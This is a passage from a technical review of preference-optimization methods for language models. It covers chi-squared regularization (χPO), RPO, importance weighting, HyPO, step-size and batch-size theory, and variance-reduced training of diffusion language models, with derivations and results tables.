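χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]².

The same answer contributes ½ · 0.0001 · 999², or about 49.9, to the chi-squared divergence. The other answers lower the total KL divergence to 0.60 and hardly change the chi-squared divergence.

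If a learned reward overrates this answer by 1, the shift raises the expected learned reward by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for the shift is 0.06, so the policy gains by exploiting the error. The chi-squared penalty would be 5.0. If the learned reward is 1 for this answer and 0 for all others, the KL target policy gives this answer probability 0.69. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient lowers that probability to 0.0009.

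Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. When rewards lie between 0 and R, adding the chi-squared penalty lowers the target policy's largest possible density ratio from about e^(R/β) to about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio falls from about 22,026 to about 11, ignoring that factor.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

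The chi-squared divergence also measures how far a reward error can grow outside the data. Let e be the error of a learned reward, and let ε² be its mean square on answers from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the answers of a policy π satisfies

E_π[|e|] ≤ ε · √C(π), where C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

C(π) measures coverage by averaging the density ratio over the policy's answers instead of taking its maximum. In the example above, C(π) is about 101. If the only error is 1, on the rare answer, then ε = 0.01 and the bound on the policy's average error is 0.10, almost exactly the true value.

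Pessimism under uncertainty is the principle of judging each policy by the lowest value that the data allow. A penalty of β·C(π) puts this into practice, because for any β > 0

ε·√C(π) ≤ β·C(π) + ε²/(4β).

The learned reward minus β·C(π) is therefore a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. Let π̂ maximize this lower bound and let π* be any competitor. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π*, its true reward falls short of the competitor's by at most

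ε·√C(π*) + β·C(π*) + ε²/(4β).

Only the competitor's coverage appears in the bound, so one well-covered good policy is enough. Choosing β = ε/(2√C(π*)) reduces the bound to 2ε·√C(π*). This is a simplified version of the argument by Huang and colleagues, who work with reward differences. The same argument doesn't work for a KL penalty, because C(π) can be very large while the KL divergence is small.

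### Chi-squared preference optimization

To turn this into a loss on preference pairs, Huang and colleagues repeat the derivation of DPO with both penalties. The optimal policy then satisfies

r(x, y) = β·φ(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x, with φ(z) = z + log z.

The z comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from the KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, where this equation fails. Adding the logarithm with any positive weight keeps the probability above zero.

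Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) puts φ in place of the logarithm in the DPO loss:

L = −E[log σ(β·φ(π/π_ref for y_w) − β·φ(π/π_ref for y_l))].

The full algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to the range from −2R to 2R. In the gradient, each answer's term is multiplied by 1 + π/π_ref. So when an answer is already much more likely than under the reference, its implicit reward rises quickly with its probability, and a small further increase in probability is enough to fit the label.

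With n pairs sampled from the reference policy, the shortfall in true reward against any competitor π* is, for a suitable β, at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/p) / n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, p is the probability that the bound fails, and V bounds the difference in implicit reward between any two answers under any of those policies. The reference policy has C = 1, so with enough data χPO can't do much worse than its starting point. The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown in advance, and without it the bound contains C(π*) instead of its square root.

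The factor e^(2R) comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. At R = 4 it is about 3,000, and the number of preference pairs needed grows with its square.

The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the bound V. In the earlier example from Song and colleagues, a policy that gave 96% to the uncompared answer C still minimized the DPO loss. The χPO loss has a minimum at almost the same policy, because the new term is close to zero for answers that have lost most of their probability. If C has a reference probability of 10^(−9), its implicit reward under this policy is about a billion at β = 1. The theorem either excludes such policies by assumption or allows a V so large that the guarantee is vacuous. Clipping the loss doesn't help, since C is in no pair. χPO therefore needs a policy class with moderate implicit rewards. Huang and colleagues show that one exists whenever the true reward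 belongs to a known class of bounded rewards, but a neural network doesn't automatically satisfy this condition.

The guarantee also requires Bradley–Terry preferences. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a Nash policy well, with a density ratio of at most 2. Any learner still has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on at least one of these problems, however many pairs it sees. Whether an opponent can exploit a policy depends on how the opponent's answers compare with the policy's, and the data may not include the opponent's answers.

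### Four answers and a wrong guess

A small example shows how the two penalties differ. Answer A has true reward ½ and reference probability ½. Answers B and C have reference probability 1/(2n) each, and D has the remaining probability and reward 0. The learner knows that one of B and C has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. With n = 100 pairs, about 13% of datasets contain neither B nor C. Suppose this happens and the learner guesses that C has reward 1 when B does.

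At β = 0.1, DPO then gives C a probability of 0.60, and the resulting policy has an expected reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. χPO gives A a probability of 0.93 and has an expected reward of 0.47. DPO also lowers the probabilities of both answers in the data, A and D, so a wrong guess about uncompared answers can cause likelihood displacement.

With this one prompt, a stronger KL penalty largely fixes DPO's failure, and its expected reward is 0.42 at β = 0.22. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt to their proof, where the reward differences are small and the penalty needs to be weak. No β works well for both prompts. DPO's shortfall then shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n.

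Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

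χPO made the choice of β and training length much less critical, but it hardly raised the best result. The difference in the first row is smaller than the standard errors. χPO also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05, so it reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. At equal β, χPO has the stronger penalty, which means that a single row can't show whether the shape of the penalty matters or only its strength. The comparison across rows is better evidence, since neither value of β lets DPO train for long without damage.

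### The supervised loss as an adversary

A common and simpler remedy is to add the supervised loss on preferred answers, −log π(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this combination from a game between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward. The policy maximizes, and the adversary minimizes,

η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L_data(r).

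L_data(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward r on the preference pairs. The second average is over a baseline policy, which is needed because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. The adversary looks for a reward that fits the data well but gives the policy a low average reward relative to the baseline. Where data are plentiful, such a reward would fit too poorly. But the adversary can assign low rewards to unfamiliar answers with almost no loss of fit, so the policy learns not to rely on them.

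As written, the policy moves first. If the order of the two players can be swapped, the policy's best response to each reward r is the familiar target policy π_r, and its value is β·log Z. The adversary then minimizes

η · E_base[β·log Z − r] + L_data(r).

Since r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z, the first average equals −β·E_base[log π_r] plus a constant. Writing the reward in terms of the policy turns L_data into the DPO loss, and the result is

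L = η·β · E_base[−log π(y | x)] + L_DPO.

When the preferred answers are the baseline, the first term is the supervised loss. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). In DPO, β changes only the weight of each pair's gradient, while the supervised term also changes the direction of the update.

Their theorem sets β = 1/√N for N pairs and η to the same order. It bounds the shortfall in true reward against any policy π by

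[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (c² + 1) · ι + 4·KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N).

The constant c measures how well the data cover π and the baseline, and ι is the square root of the logarithm of the size of the reward class, suitably counted. With c = 1, R = 1, ι = 3 and a KL divergence of 2, keeping the shortfall to at most 0.1 requires about 280,000 pairs. For a neural network with billions of parameters, ι would be in the tens of thousands or more.

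The argument's weak point is swapping the order of play. The swap requires that for any two rewards in the class, the class also contains a third that does at least as well for the adversary as their weighted average under every policy. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but neural networks in general do not.

In the example with four answers, the learner considered only two rewards, one favouring B and one favouring C. The supervised term is the same for both, so it can't prevent the wrong guess, and Huang and colleagues prove that RPO then fails just as DPO does. If the class also contains the average of the two rewards, the supervised term leads the learner to choose that average. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives A a probability of 97% and has an expected reward of 0.50. The supervised loss is therefore an effective form of pessimism if the model can express compromises between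 the rewards that fit the data.

The effect of the supervised term also depends on the baseline. When the baseline is the reference policy, the term equals the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) of Fisch and colleagues up to a constant, so it restores a finite optimum on pairs with one label. When the baseline is the preferred answers, the term moves probability away from answers that appear in no pair, but the preferred answer's probability can still go to 1.

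Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models with DPO and with RPO, using held-out prompts to choose η = 0.005. RPO kept the preferred answers clearly more likely than DPO did. GPT-4 preferred the RPO models' answers to the DPO models' in 56% of comparisons for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With only 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is convincing alone. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 15.4% to 15.5% for Gemma.

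### Reweighting pairs by their current probability

Nguyen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and try to make it work as it does with on-policy data. They multiply each pair's loss by the importance weight

w = [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)],

which makes pairs sampled from the reference count as though the current policy had written them. If both policies give positive probability to the same answers, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss.

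An unbiased estimate can still be useless if its variance is high. For two answers sampled independently from the reference, the average of w² is C(π)², so the chi-squared divergence also determines when this method works. For the policy that raised the rare answer to 0.1, 60,000 weighted pairs provide about as much information as six unweighted ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which limits the variance but introduces bias. They give no bound for finite data.

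In practice, the weights mainly limit further change to the policy. Once both answers in a pair have lost most of their probability, the pair's weight is close to zero and the pair stops moving the policy. In the example with 96% on C, a pair of A and B has a weight of 0.0012. The weights can't reverse the loss, because nothing moves probability back from C.

### Mixed results on newer models

Nguyen and colleagues also compared these remedies on Llama-3.2-3B. In a summarization task with a known reward model and weak regularization (β = 0.01), DPO and RPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. χPO and importance weighting avoided the decline, and importance weighting stopped at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without validation data.

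The results were less favourable to the theory at a more ordinary setting, with β = 0.05 and one epoch. The dialogue columns show win rates against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

| Method | Dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | Dialogue, reward model as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 81.8% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 81.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
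| χPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance weighting | 74.0% | 84.6% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the two methods with finite-sample guarantees scored about 4 points lower than plain DPO, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. The AlpacaEval differences are too small to rank the methods. Importance weighting, which has the weakest theorem of the three, did best on dialogue. A stronger penalty seems to protect against the effects of weak regularization and long training, but at moderate settings it can reduce quality.

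Two 2026 papers report a similar drawback when a learned reward is used to pick the best of N sampled answers, without any training. In this setting, a KL penalty leads to weights that grow exponentially with the reward, and a chi-squared penalty to weights that grow linearly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate instead of expected reward. They prove that plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, while the chi-squared version can do arbitrarily worse than a different regularizer they propose. They also note that tuned best-of-N mostly beat the chi-squared version in earlier experiments.

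*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds that whether pessimism helps depends on the prompt. It helps when many answers score near the maximum, where errors in the reward model are most likely to determine which answer is chosen. When high scores are rare, pessimism rejects good answers. Their method estimates which case applies and adjusts the penalty for each prompt. These results don't transfer directly to χPO, but they show that the case for pessimism depends on the measure of success and the distribution of rewards.

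### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

The reference can also hold the policy back too much. Let δ again be log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and let δ_ref be its value under the reference. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient is σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)), which shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1, δ_ref = −3 and δ = −1, so the policy still prefers the rejected answer, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12. Without the reference term, it would be 0.73.

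*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had already shown in 2024 that DPO must reach a very low loss to correct pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. When δ reaches zero, the loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(β·δ_ref)). With β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −46.7, which is one standard deviation in the measurements of Yang and colleagues, the loss is 0.009, compared with 0.69 at the start of training.

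A better reference helps only a little. Yuan and colleagues measured δ_ref on UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the version already trained on preferences ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces δ_ref with max(0, δ_ref). This leaves the loss unchanged on pairs that the reference ranks correctly and ignores the reference on the others.

This small change in the code is a large departure from the KL penalty. In the earlier example, where the KL target leaves B 333 times as likely as A, HyPO's optimum with unlimited labels makes A twice as likely as B. This optimum therefore differs from the RLHF target, and no theorem describes the policy HyPO approaches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise, because it updates the policy strongly on exactly those pairs that the reference ranks opposite to the label, and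 the reference's ranking may be correct.

With the same reference model and settings on Llama-3-8B, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons against DPO. The gains on the main benchmarks are larger, but those runs also used a better reference model and an added margin. The full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3, and about 4.7 of those points came from the change to the loss alone.

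Length may explain part of the gain on other models. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full recipe raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9%, but the length-controlled win rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%. Long answers have low total probability, so a reference model tends to rank a pair wrongly when the preferred answer is longer. HyPO pushes harder on those pairs.

The table compares the methods. "Covered" means that C(π*), or a similar constant, is moderate.

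| Method | What the theorem assumes | What it guarantees | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with its KL penalty | Data that cover all policies | A small shortfall with enough data | Win rate of 14.7% after one epoch at β = 0.005 (Pythia-1B) |
| χPO | Bradley–Terry preferences, a class that contains the target, bounded implicit rewards | A shortfall of order 1/√n against any covered policy | 50.6% in the same test; 67.2% on dialogue, against 71.1% for DPO (Llama-3.2-3B) |
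| RPO | Bradley–Terry preferences, a convex-like class that contains the true reward | A shortfall of order 1/√N against any covered policy | 54–56% in direct comparisons with DPO (7B models); 66.5% on dialogue, against 71.1% |
| Importance weighting | Equal support and no cap on the weights | An unbiased estimate of the online loss, with no finite-sample bound | 74.0% on dialogue, against 71.1% |
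| HyPO | No convergence theorem | None for the final policy | 55.9% in direct comparisons with DPO (Llama-3-8B) |

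## Whether step sizes, batch sizes and variance reduction stabilize training

The guarantees for DPO, χPO and RPO describe the policy at the optimum of a loss, but a real run approaches that optimum in a limited number of noisy steps. Developers choose the step size, the number of preference pairs per step and how accurately to estimate the gradient. Some of these choices affect only training speed, while others change the final policy.

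### The largest stable step

Take a log-linear policy and a single pair with feature difference v. The curvature of the DPO loss along v is

β² · σ′(β·m) · ‖v‖² ≤ β²‖v‖²/4.

Near a minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 minus η times the curvature. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so every step size below

8 / (β²‖v‖²)

is stable. In a table with one score per answer, ‖v‖² = 2 and the limit is 4/β², which is 4 at β = 1 and 400 at β = 0.1. With many pairs, the loss averages their curvatures, so the limit for the longest feature difference is safe for the whole dataset.

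The labels determine whether a larger step does harm. If the pair has only one label, a step of any size raises the margin and lowers the loss. If the votes split evenly, the loss is lowest at m = 0, where its curvature is greatest, so the step-size limit is exact. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the oscillation above that limit. With β = ‖v‖ = 1 and a step size of 10, the policy's implied probability that A beats B eventually alternates between about 86% and 14%.

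Lopsided votes reduce the curvature at the minimum and so allow larger steps near it. If A wins 99% of the time, the local step-size limit rises from 8 to 202. But Meng and colleagues prove that staying below the local limit doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting point. In one dimension, steps up to half the limit always converge, but for every larger step up to the limit, some dataset makes gradient descent cycle. In higher dimensions, cycles can occur at smaller fractions of the local limit, though never below the classical limit.

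These results cover plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales gradients, which cancels an overall factor such as β, so the formula doesn't give a learning rate for language models.

### Why noise pushes margins outward

Flat regions of the loss allow larger steps, but they also slow convergence. With a step size of half the classical limit, each step near the optimum multiplies the error by 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for A. This factor is 0.25 for p = 0.75. For p = 0.98 it is 0.92, so halving the error takes between eight and nine steps, and for p = 0.999 halving it takes about 173.

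The flatness also makes the margin more likely to end up far too large than far too small. The average push on the margin is proportional to p − σ(β·m). At p = 0.98, this difference can approach 0.98 when the margin is too small, but only −0.02 when it is too large. Training therefore corrects random gradient errors more weakly when they make the margin too large. With small steps and noise of constant strength, the log probability of a large error falls 49 times more slowly with distance above the target margin than below it.

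Shi and colleagues prove that their samplers tolerate such noise if it is small. The noise scale τ is roughly the standard deviation of the error that each step adds to an answer's implicit reward. If τ is below 1/576 and the step size is constant at 1/β² divided by the number of answers, the root mean square error in any reward difference is at most 14τ after about log(1/τ) steps. At τ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps.

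With two answers of equal reward, a step that uses N votes has τ = 1/√N, so noise as small as the theorem requires takes more than 330,000 votes per step. The sampler based on the current model also needs a safeguard. The algorithm discards some pairs drawn from the deliberately good and deliberately bad distributions when their implicit reward gap exceeds 1. At a gap of 3, it discards about 85% of them.

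Shi and colleagues prove no such theorem for uniform sampling, and they leave a lower bound as an open problem. Their proof of linear convergence with exact gradients requires the slope of the sigmoid σ to stay above a positive minimum, but noise can push the margins into regions where the slope is almost zero.

A slower guarantee does follow from a classical argument. Suppose that the policy is a table, preferences follow Bradley–Terry, a fixed sampler compares all answers and every step uses a fresh label. The gradient from one pair has length at most β√2, and the loss is convex, so the expected squared distance to the optimum θ* satisfies

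E‖θ_(n+1) − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_n − θ*‖² − 2η_n · (L(θ_n) − L*) + 2β²η_n².

If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the last term can add only a finite amount, which keeps the iterates bounded without projection. If the step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, the excess loss must also come back to zero, and the policy converges to the target with probability one. With a constant step size η, the average excess loss over T steps is instead at most

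D²/(2ηT) + β²η,

where D is the initial distance from the optimum. So the missing guarantee for uniform sampling concerns the fast rate, and convergence itself is not in doubt in this setting.

### Constant, linear and cosine schedules

The Robbins–Monro conditions concern step sizes over infinitely many updates, so they do not apply to practical schedules, which are finite. Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first tenth of the run and then lowered it linearly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, used the same warmup but a cosine decay, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7) and β = 0.1.

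The two Robbins–Monro sums are still useful for comparing such schedules. The table gives each sum as a share of its value for a constant schedule with the same peak and number of steps. Both decaying schedules have a 10% warmup and end at zero.

| Schedule | Sum of step sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% |
| Linear decay | 50% | 33% |
| Cosine decay | 50% | 37% |

Linear and cosine decay are therefore nearly interchangeable by these measures. At the same peak step size, a constant schedule follows the gradient flow twice as far as a decaying one, so comparing the two also compares different lengths of training.

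When the loss has a finite optimum, further training does no harm once it reaches that optimum, but when each pair has only one label, further training keeps raising the margins. Late in training on a single pair, doubling the sum of the step sizes adds about (log 2)/β to the margin. At β = 0.1 this is 6.9, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by another factor of about 1,000.

Shrinking step sizes may also explain why one run levelled off. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the human-labelled pairs in UltraFeedback. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 36.5% after about 64% of the data and ended at 36.4%. If that share refers to the whole run, the final 36% contained less than 9% of the total step length, so the flat curve there is weak evidence of what further training at a higher learning rate would do.

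Evidence about the learning rate is weaker, because experiments often change something else at the same time. Luo and colleagues repeated the Gemma safety experiment with a lower learning rate and a shorter run, and avoided most of the drop in refusals, but the result doesn't show which change was responsible. The load-balancing problem in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* suggests that a low learning rate can also cause problems if other updates don't shrink with it.

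### Very large steps on pairs with one label

If a log-linear policy can rank every labelled pair correctly, DPO is logistic regression on linearly separable data. Starting from the reference policy corresponds to starting the regression at zero, as in recent work on very large steps. In the table, the features have length at most 1, ε is the target loss, and the step counts omit logarithmic factors unless they are the main term. The separation γ is the smallest projection of any pair's feature difference onto the best common direction.

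| Analysis | Step size, times β² | Steps to reach loss ε |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | below 8 | order 1/ε |
| Earlier large-step theory | order 1/√ε | order 1/√ε |
| Gong and Li | 1/ε | a power of log(1/ε) |
| Musat and Boumal | above a threshold that depends on the data and ε | a fixed number, whatever ε is |

The result in the third row comes from *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026). The loss may oscillate at first, but once it falls below the reciprocal of the step size, it decreases at every step. The power of the logarithm can be very large. For example, it is 228 when the separation is 0.1 and the feature differences span at least 114 dimensions.

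*Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) explains why the number of steps can stop depending on ε. As the step size grows, each pair's weight approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly and 0 if it ranks it correctly. Gradient descent then acts like the perceptron, an algorithm that updates only on mistakes. It ranks n pairs correctly after at most about 4n/γ² steps, and a larger step size makes the loss as small as desired without adding steps.

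For DPO, this speed also has a drawback, because the theorems describe how to reach a degenerate optimum quickly. On a single pair at β = 0.1, a loss of 10^(−6) means a margin of 138, which multiplies the odds by about 10^60. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) reports exponential convergence without oscillation from step sizes that increase during training, whereas a Robbins–Monro schedule decreases them. A penalty on the squared length of the parameters makes the optimum finite, and *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that large steps can still converge to it from any starting point.

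Random mini-batches don't prevent convergence on separable data. Musat and Boumal describe a 2026 result by Emmanouilidis and colleagues in which training with a constant step size reaches a region of low loss and returns there after noise pushes it out. Once the model ranks every pair correctly by a wide margin, every gradient is close to zero, so the noise fades without any need to shrink the step size. The noise doesn't fade this way when labels conflict, because the conflicting gradients cancel only on average.

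Step size can also change the direction in which the parameters move. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the loss e^(−x)·y², where x is like a direction that improves every pair and y is like a direction of high curvature. With step size η, each step multiplies y by 1 − 2η·e^(−x) and adds η·e^(−x)·y² to x. If η is large, y overshoots zero and grows in magnitude, but its growth pushes x up, which flattens the loss and ends the oscillation.

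Starting from x = 0 and y = 0.1, two steps of size 10 give x ≈ 32.8 and y ≈ 32.5, where the loss is below 10^(−11) and further steps barely move either value. Steps of size 0.1 also bring the loss to zero, but they end near x = 0.003 and y = 0. For symmetric classification data, Tarmoun and colleagues prove that large steps can leave such a difference in parameters at any finite time, even though the direction of the parameters eventually becomes the same. In a preference model, this difference could change the probabilities of answers that no preference pair contains.

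### Noise from labels and from sampled pairs

A fresh label on a pair contributes a gradient proportional to β·(z − σ(β·m))·v, where z is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. If A wins with probability p = 0.75 and ‖v‖ = 1, the average gradient at the start of training has size 0.25β, and randomness in the label gives it a standard deviation of 0.43β. Averaging 32 such labels reduces the standard deviation to about 0.08β.

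The gradient also varies with the choice of pair, because p − σ(β·m) differs between pairs. If the policy can match all the preferences, this variation vanishes at the optimum, but label noise of variance β²p(1 − p)‖v‖² remains. With a constant step size, this noise keeps the policy moving around the optimum.

In a fixed dataset, each pair keeps the label it received, so a larger mini-batch only gives a more accurate gradient of the same flawed loss. Reducing the error requires more labels or replacing each binary label with a probability. Shi and colleagues use probabilities in their language-model experiments. They train on both orderings of a pair and weight each by the sigmoid of a multiple of its reward difference. This removes the randomness of the label but keeps any errors in the reward model.

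### Estimated likelihoods in diffusion language models

Ordinary language models compute an answer's log-probability exactly. Masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over several rounds, can't do so without a lot of computation. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds it. The ELBO is an average over random masking levels and random choices of which tokens to mask, so training estimates it from a few samples.

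The DPO loss needs four such estimates per pair. Their combination, the preference score ŝ, takes the place of β·m and is an unbiased estimate of the score s that exact ELBOs would give. But the loss is biased, because −log σ is convex and noise therefore raises its average. To second order,

E[−log σ(ŝ)] ≈ −log σ(s) + ½ · σ′(s) · Var(ŝ).

When s = 0 and the noise has a variance of 1, the noise adds about 0.125 to a loss of 0.693. The exact increase for Gaussian noise is 0.113.

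This bias can move the optimum. If A wins 75% of the time, the correct reward gap is 1.10. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 in the score, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.3, because noise flattens the logistic curve and a larger gap is needed to match the 75% win rate. If the noise depends on the model's parameters, training can also lower the loss by making the estimates less variable, without fitting the preferences any better.

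Zhu and colleagues bound the bias by the average standard deviation of ŝ. Since the second derivative of the loss never exceeds 1/4, the average of Var(ŝ)/8 is also a bound, and it is tighter whenever the variance is below 64. They also split the variance of the loss over a batch of b pairs into

(V_data + V_pref) / b,

where V_data comes from the choice of pairs and V_pref from the ELBO estimates. A larger batch shrinks both terms but leaves the bias unchanged, since the logistic function acts on each pair before the averaging. Only more accurate estimates for each pair can reduce the bias.

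Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) improves its ELBO estimates in three ways. It uses more samples per answer, takes each sample at a different masking level, and uses the same random masks for the policy and the reference. Using different levels helps because samples at the same level share the error from choosing that level. Sharing the masks helps because the score contains the difference between the two models' ELBOs, so errors common to both cancel.

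The 8-billion-parameter diffusion model LLaDA was trained on 350,000 preference pairs for one epoch. The table gives the ablation scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and difficult user requests (Arena-Hard).

| Masking levels × masks per level | Shared masks | Variance of ŝ | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
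| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Before preference training, LLaDA scored 78.6 on GSM8K. Training with one sample per answer added 1.5 points, and using eight samples added another 3.2. With eight samples, preference training took about eight times as much computation, but still less than 0.5% of the amount used for pretraining.

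The last row doesn't fit a simple link between variance and quality. Without shared masks, the variance rose about a thousandfold, but GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points and Arena-Hard had its best score. With a standard deviation near 47, a pair's weight is close to 0 or 1 almost at random. If most pairs have noise this large, their weights each average near one half whatever their margins, which amounts to removing DPO's weighting. Yet the scores show no sign of the degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw without that weighting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks expose the model to more varied data.

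Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, apply similar ideas to single answers labelled good or bad. Their loss compares each answer's score with a baseline, the average score of the batch. They prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch gives the centred scores a lower variance. But the original method uses the KL divergence from the reference as its baseline, so this change also alters the objective. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to LLaDA 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another.

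### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Variance can also be useful when it comes from real differences between answers. Guo and colleagues define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of P(y beats y′) over pairs of the model's answers. It ranges from 0, when every comparison is a toss-up, to 0.25, when every comparison is certain. They estimate it by sampling five answers per prompt and computing the probabilities with a reward model.

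Their theorem bounds a prompt's DPO gradient by a constant times the cube root of this variance, computed with the policy's own implicit rewards. As stated, the bound fails at the start of training. The policy then equals the reference, all implicit preferences are 50% and their variance is zero, but the gradient generally isn't. A bound with the labeller's preferences does hold at that point. If p is the probability that the labeller prefers answer i to answer j, and g_i and g_j are the gradients of their log-probabilities, then the average gradient is −β·E[(p − ½)(g_i − g_j)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most

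β · √(preference variance) · √(E‖g_i − g_j‖²).

Guo and colleagues trained separately on the half of each dataset with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
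| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The ordering is consistent, but small gradients may not explain it. In these experiments, the answer with the highest reward was always labeled preferred and the one with the lowest was labeled rejected. At the start of training, a nearly tied pair therefore gets as much weight as a clear one, even though only a small difference in score determined its labels. Dropping such prompts may help mainly by removing arbitrary labels.

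In another experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, using human labels, gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. Both runs lasted two epochs, so the smaller one took about a tenth as many steps. There was no comparison with a random 10% of prompts, so the gain could have come from better prompts or from shorter training.

### Small batches in the middle

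For on-policy DPO, where each round collects its own labels, Kim and colleagues derive a schedule for the number of pairs per round. To shrink the distance r from the target by a fixed factor, a round needs a number of pairs proportional to C(r)/r², where C is the coverage constant. This number is large far from the target because coverage is poor, and it is large again near the target because more precision is required.

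If C(r) = e^(2r), the ratio C(r)/r² is about 186 at a distance of r = 4, 7.4 at r = 1 and 442 at r = 0.05. Kim and colleagues therefore start with a large batch, shrink the batches geometrically and finish with one large batch that determines the final precision. Their proof requires C(r) to grow faster than r² at large distances.

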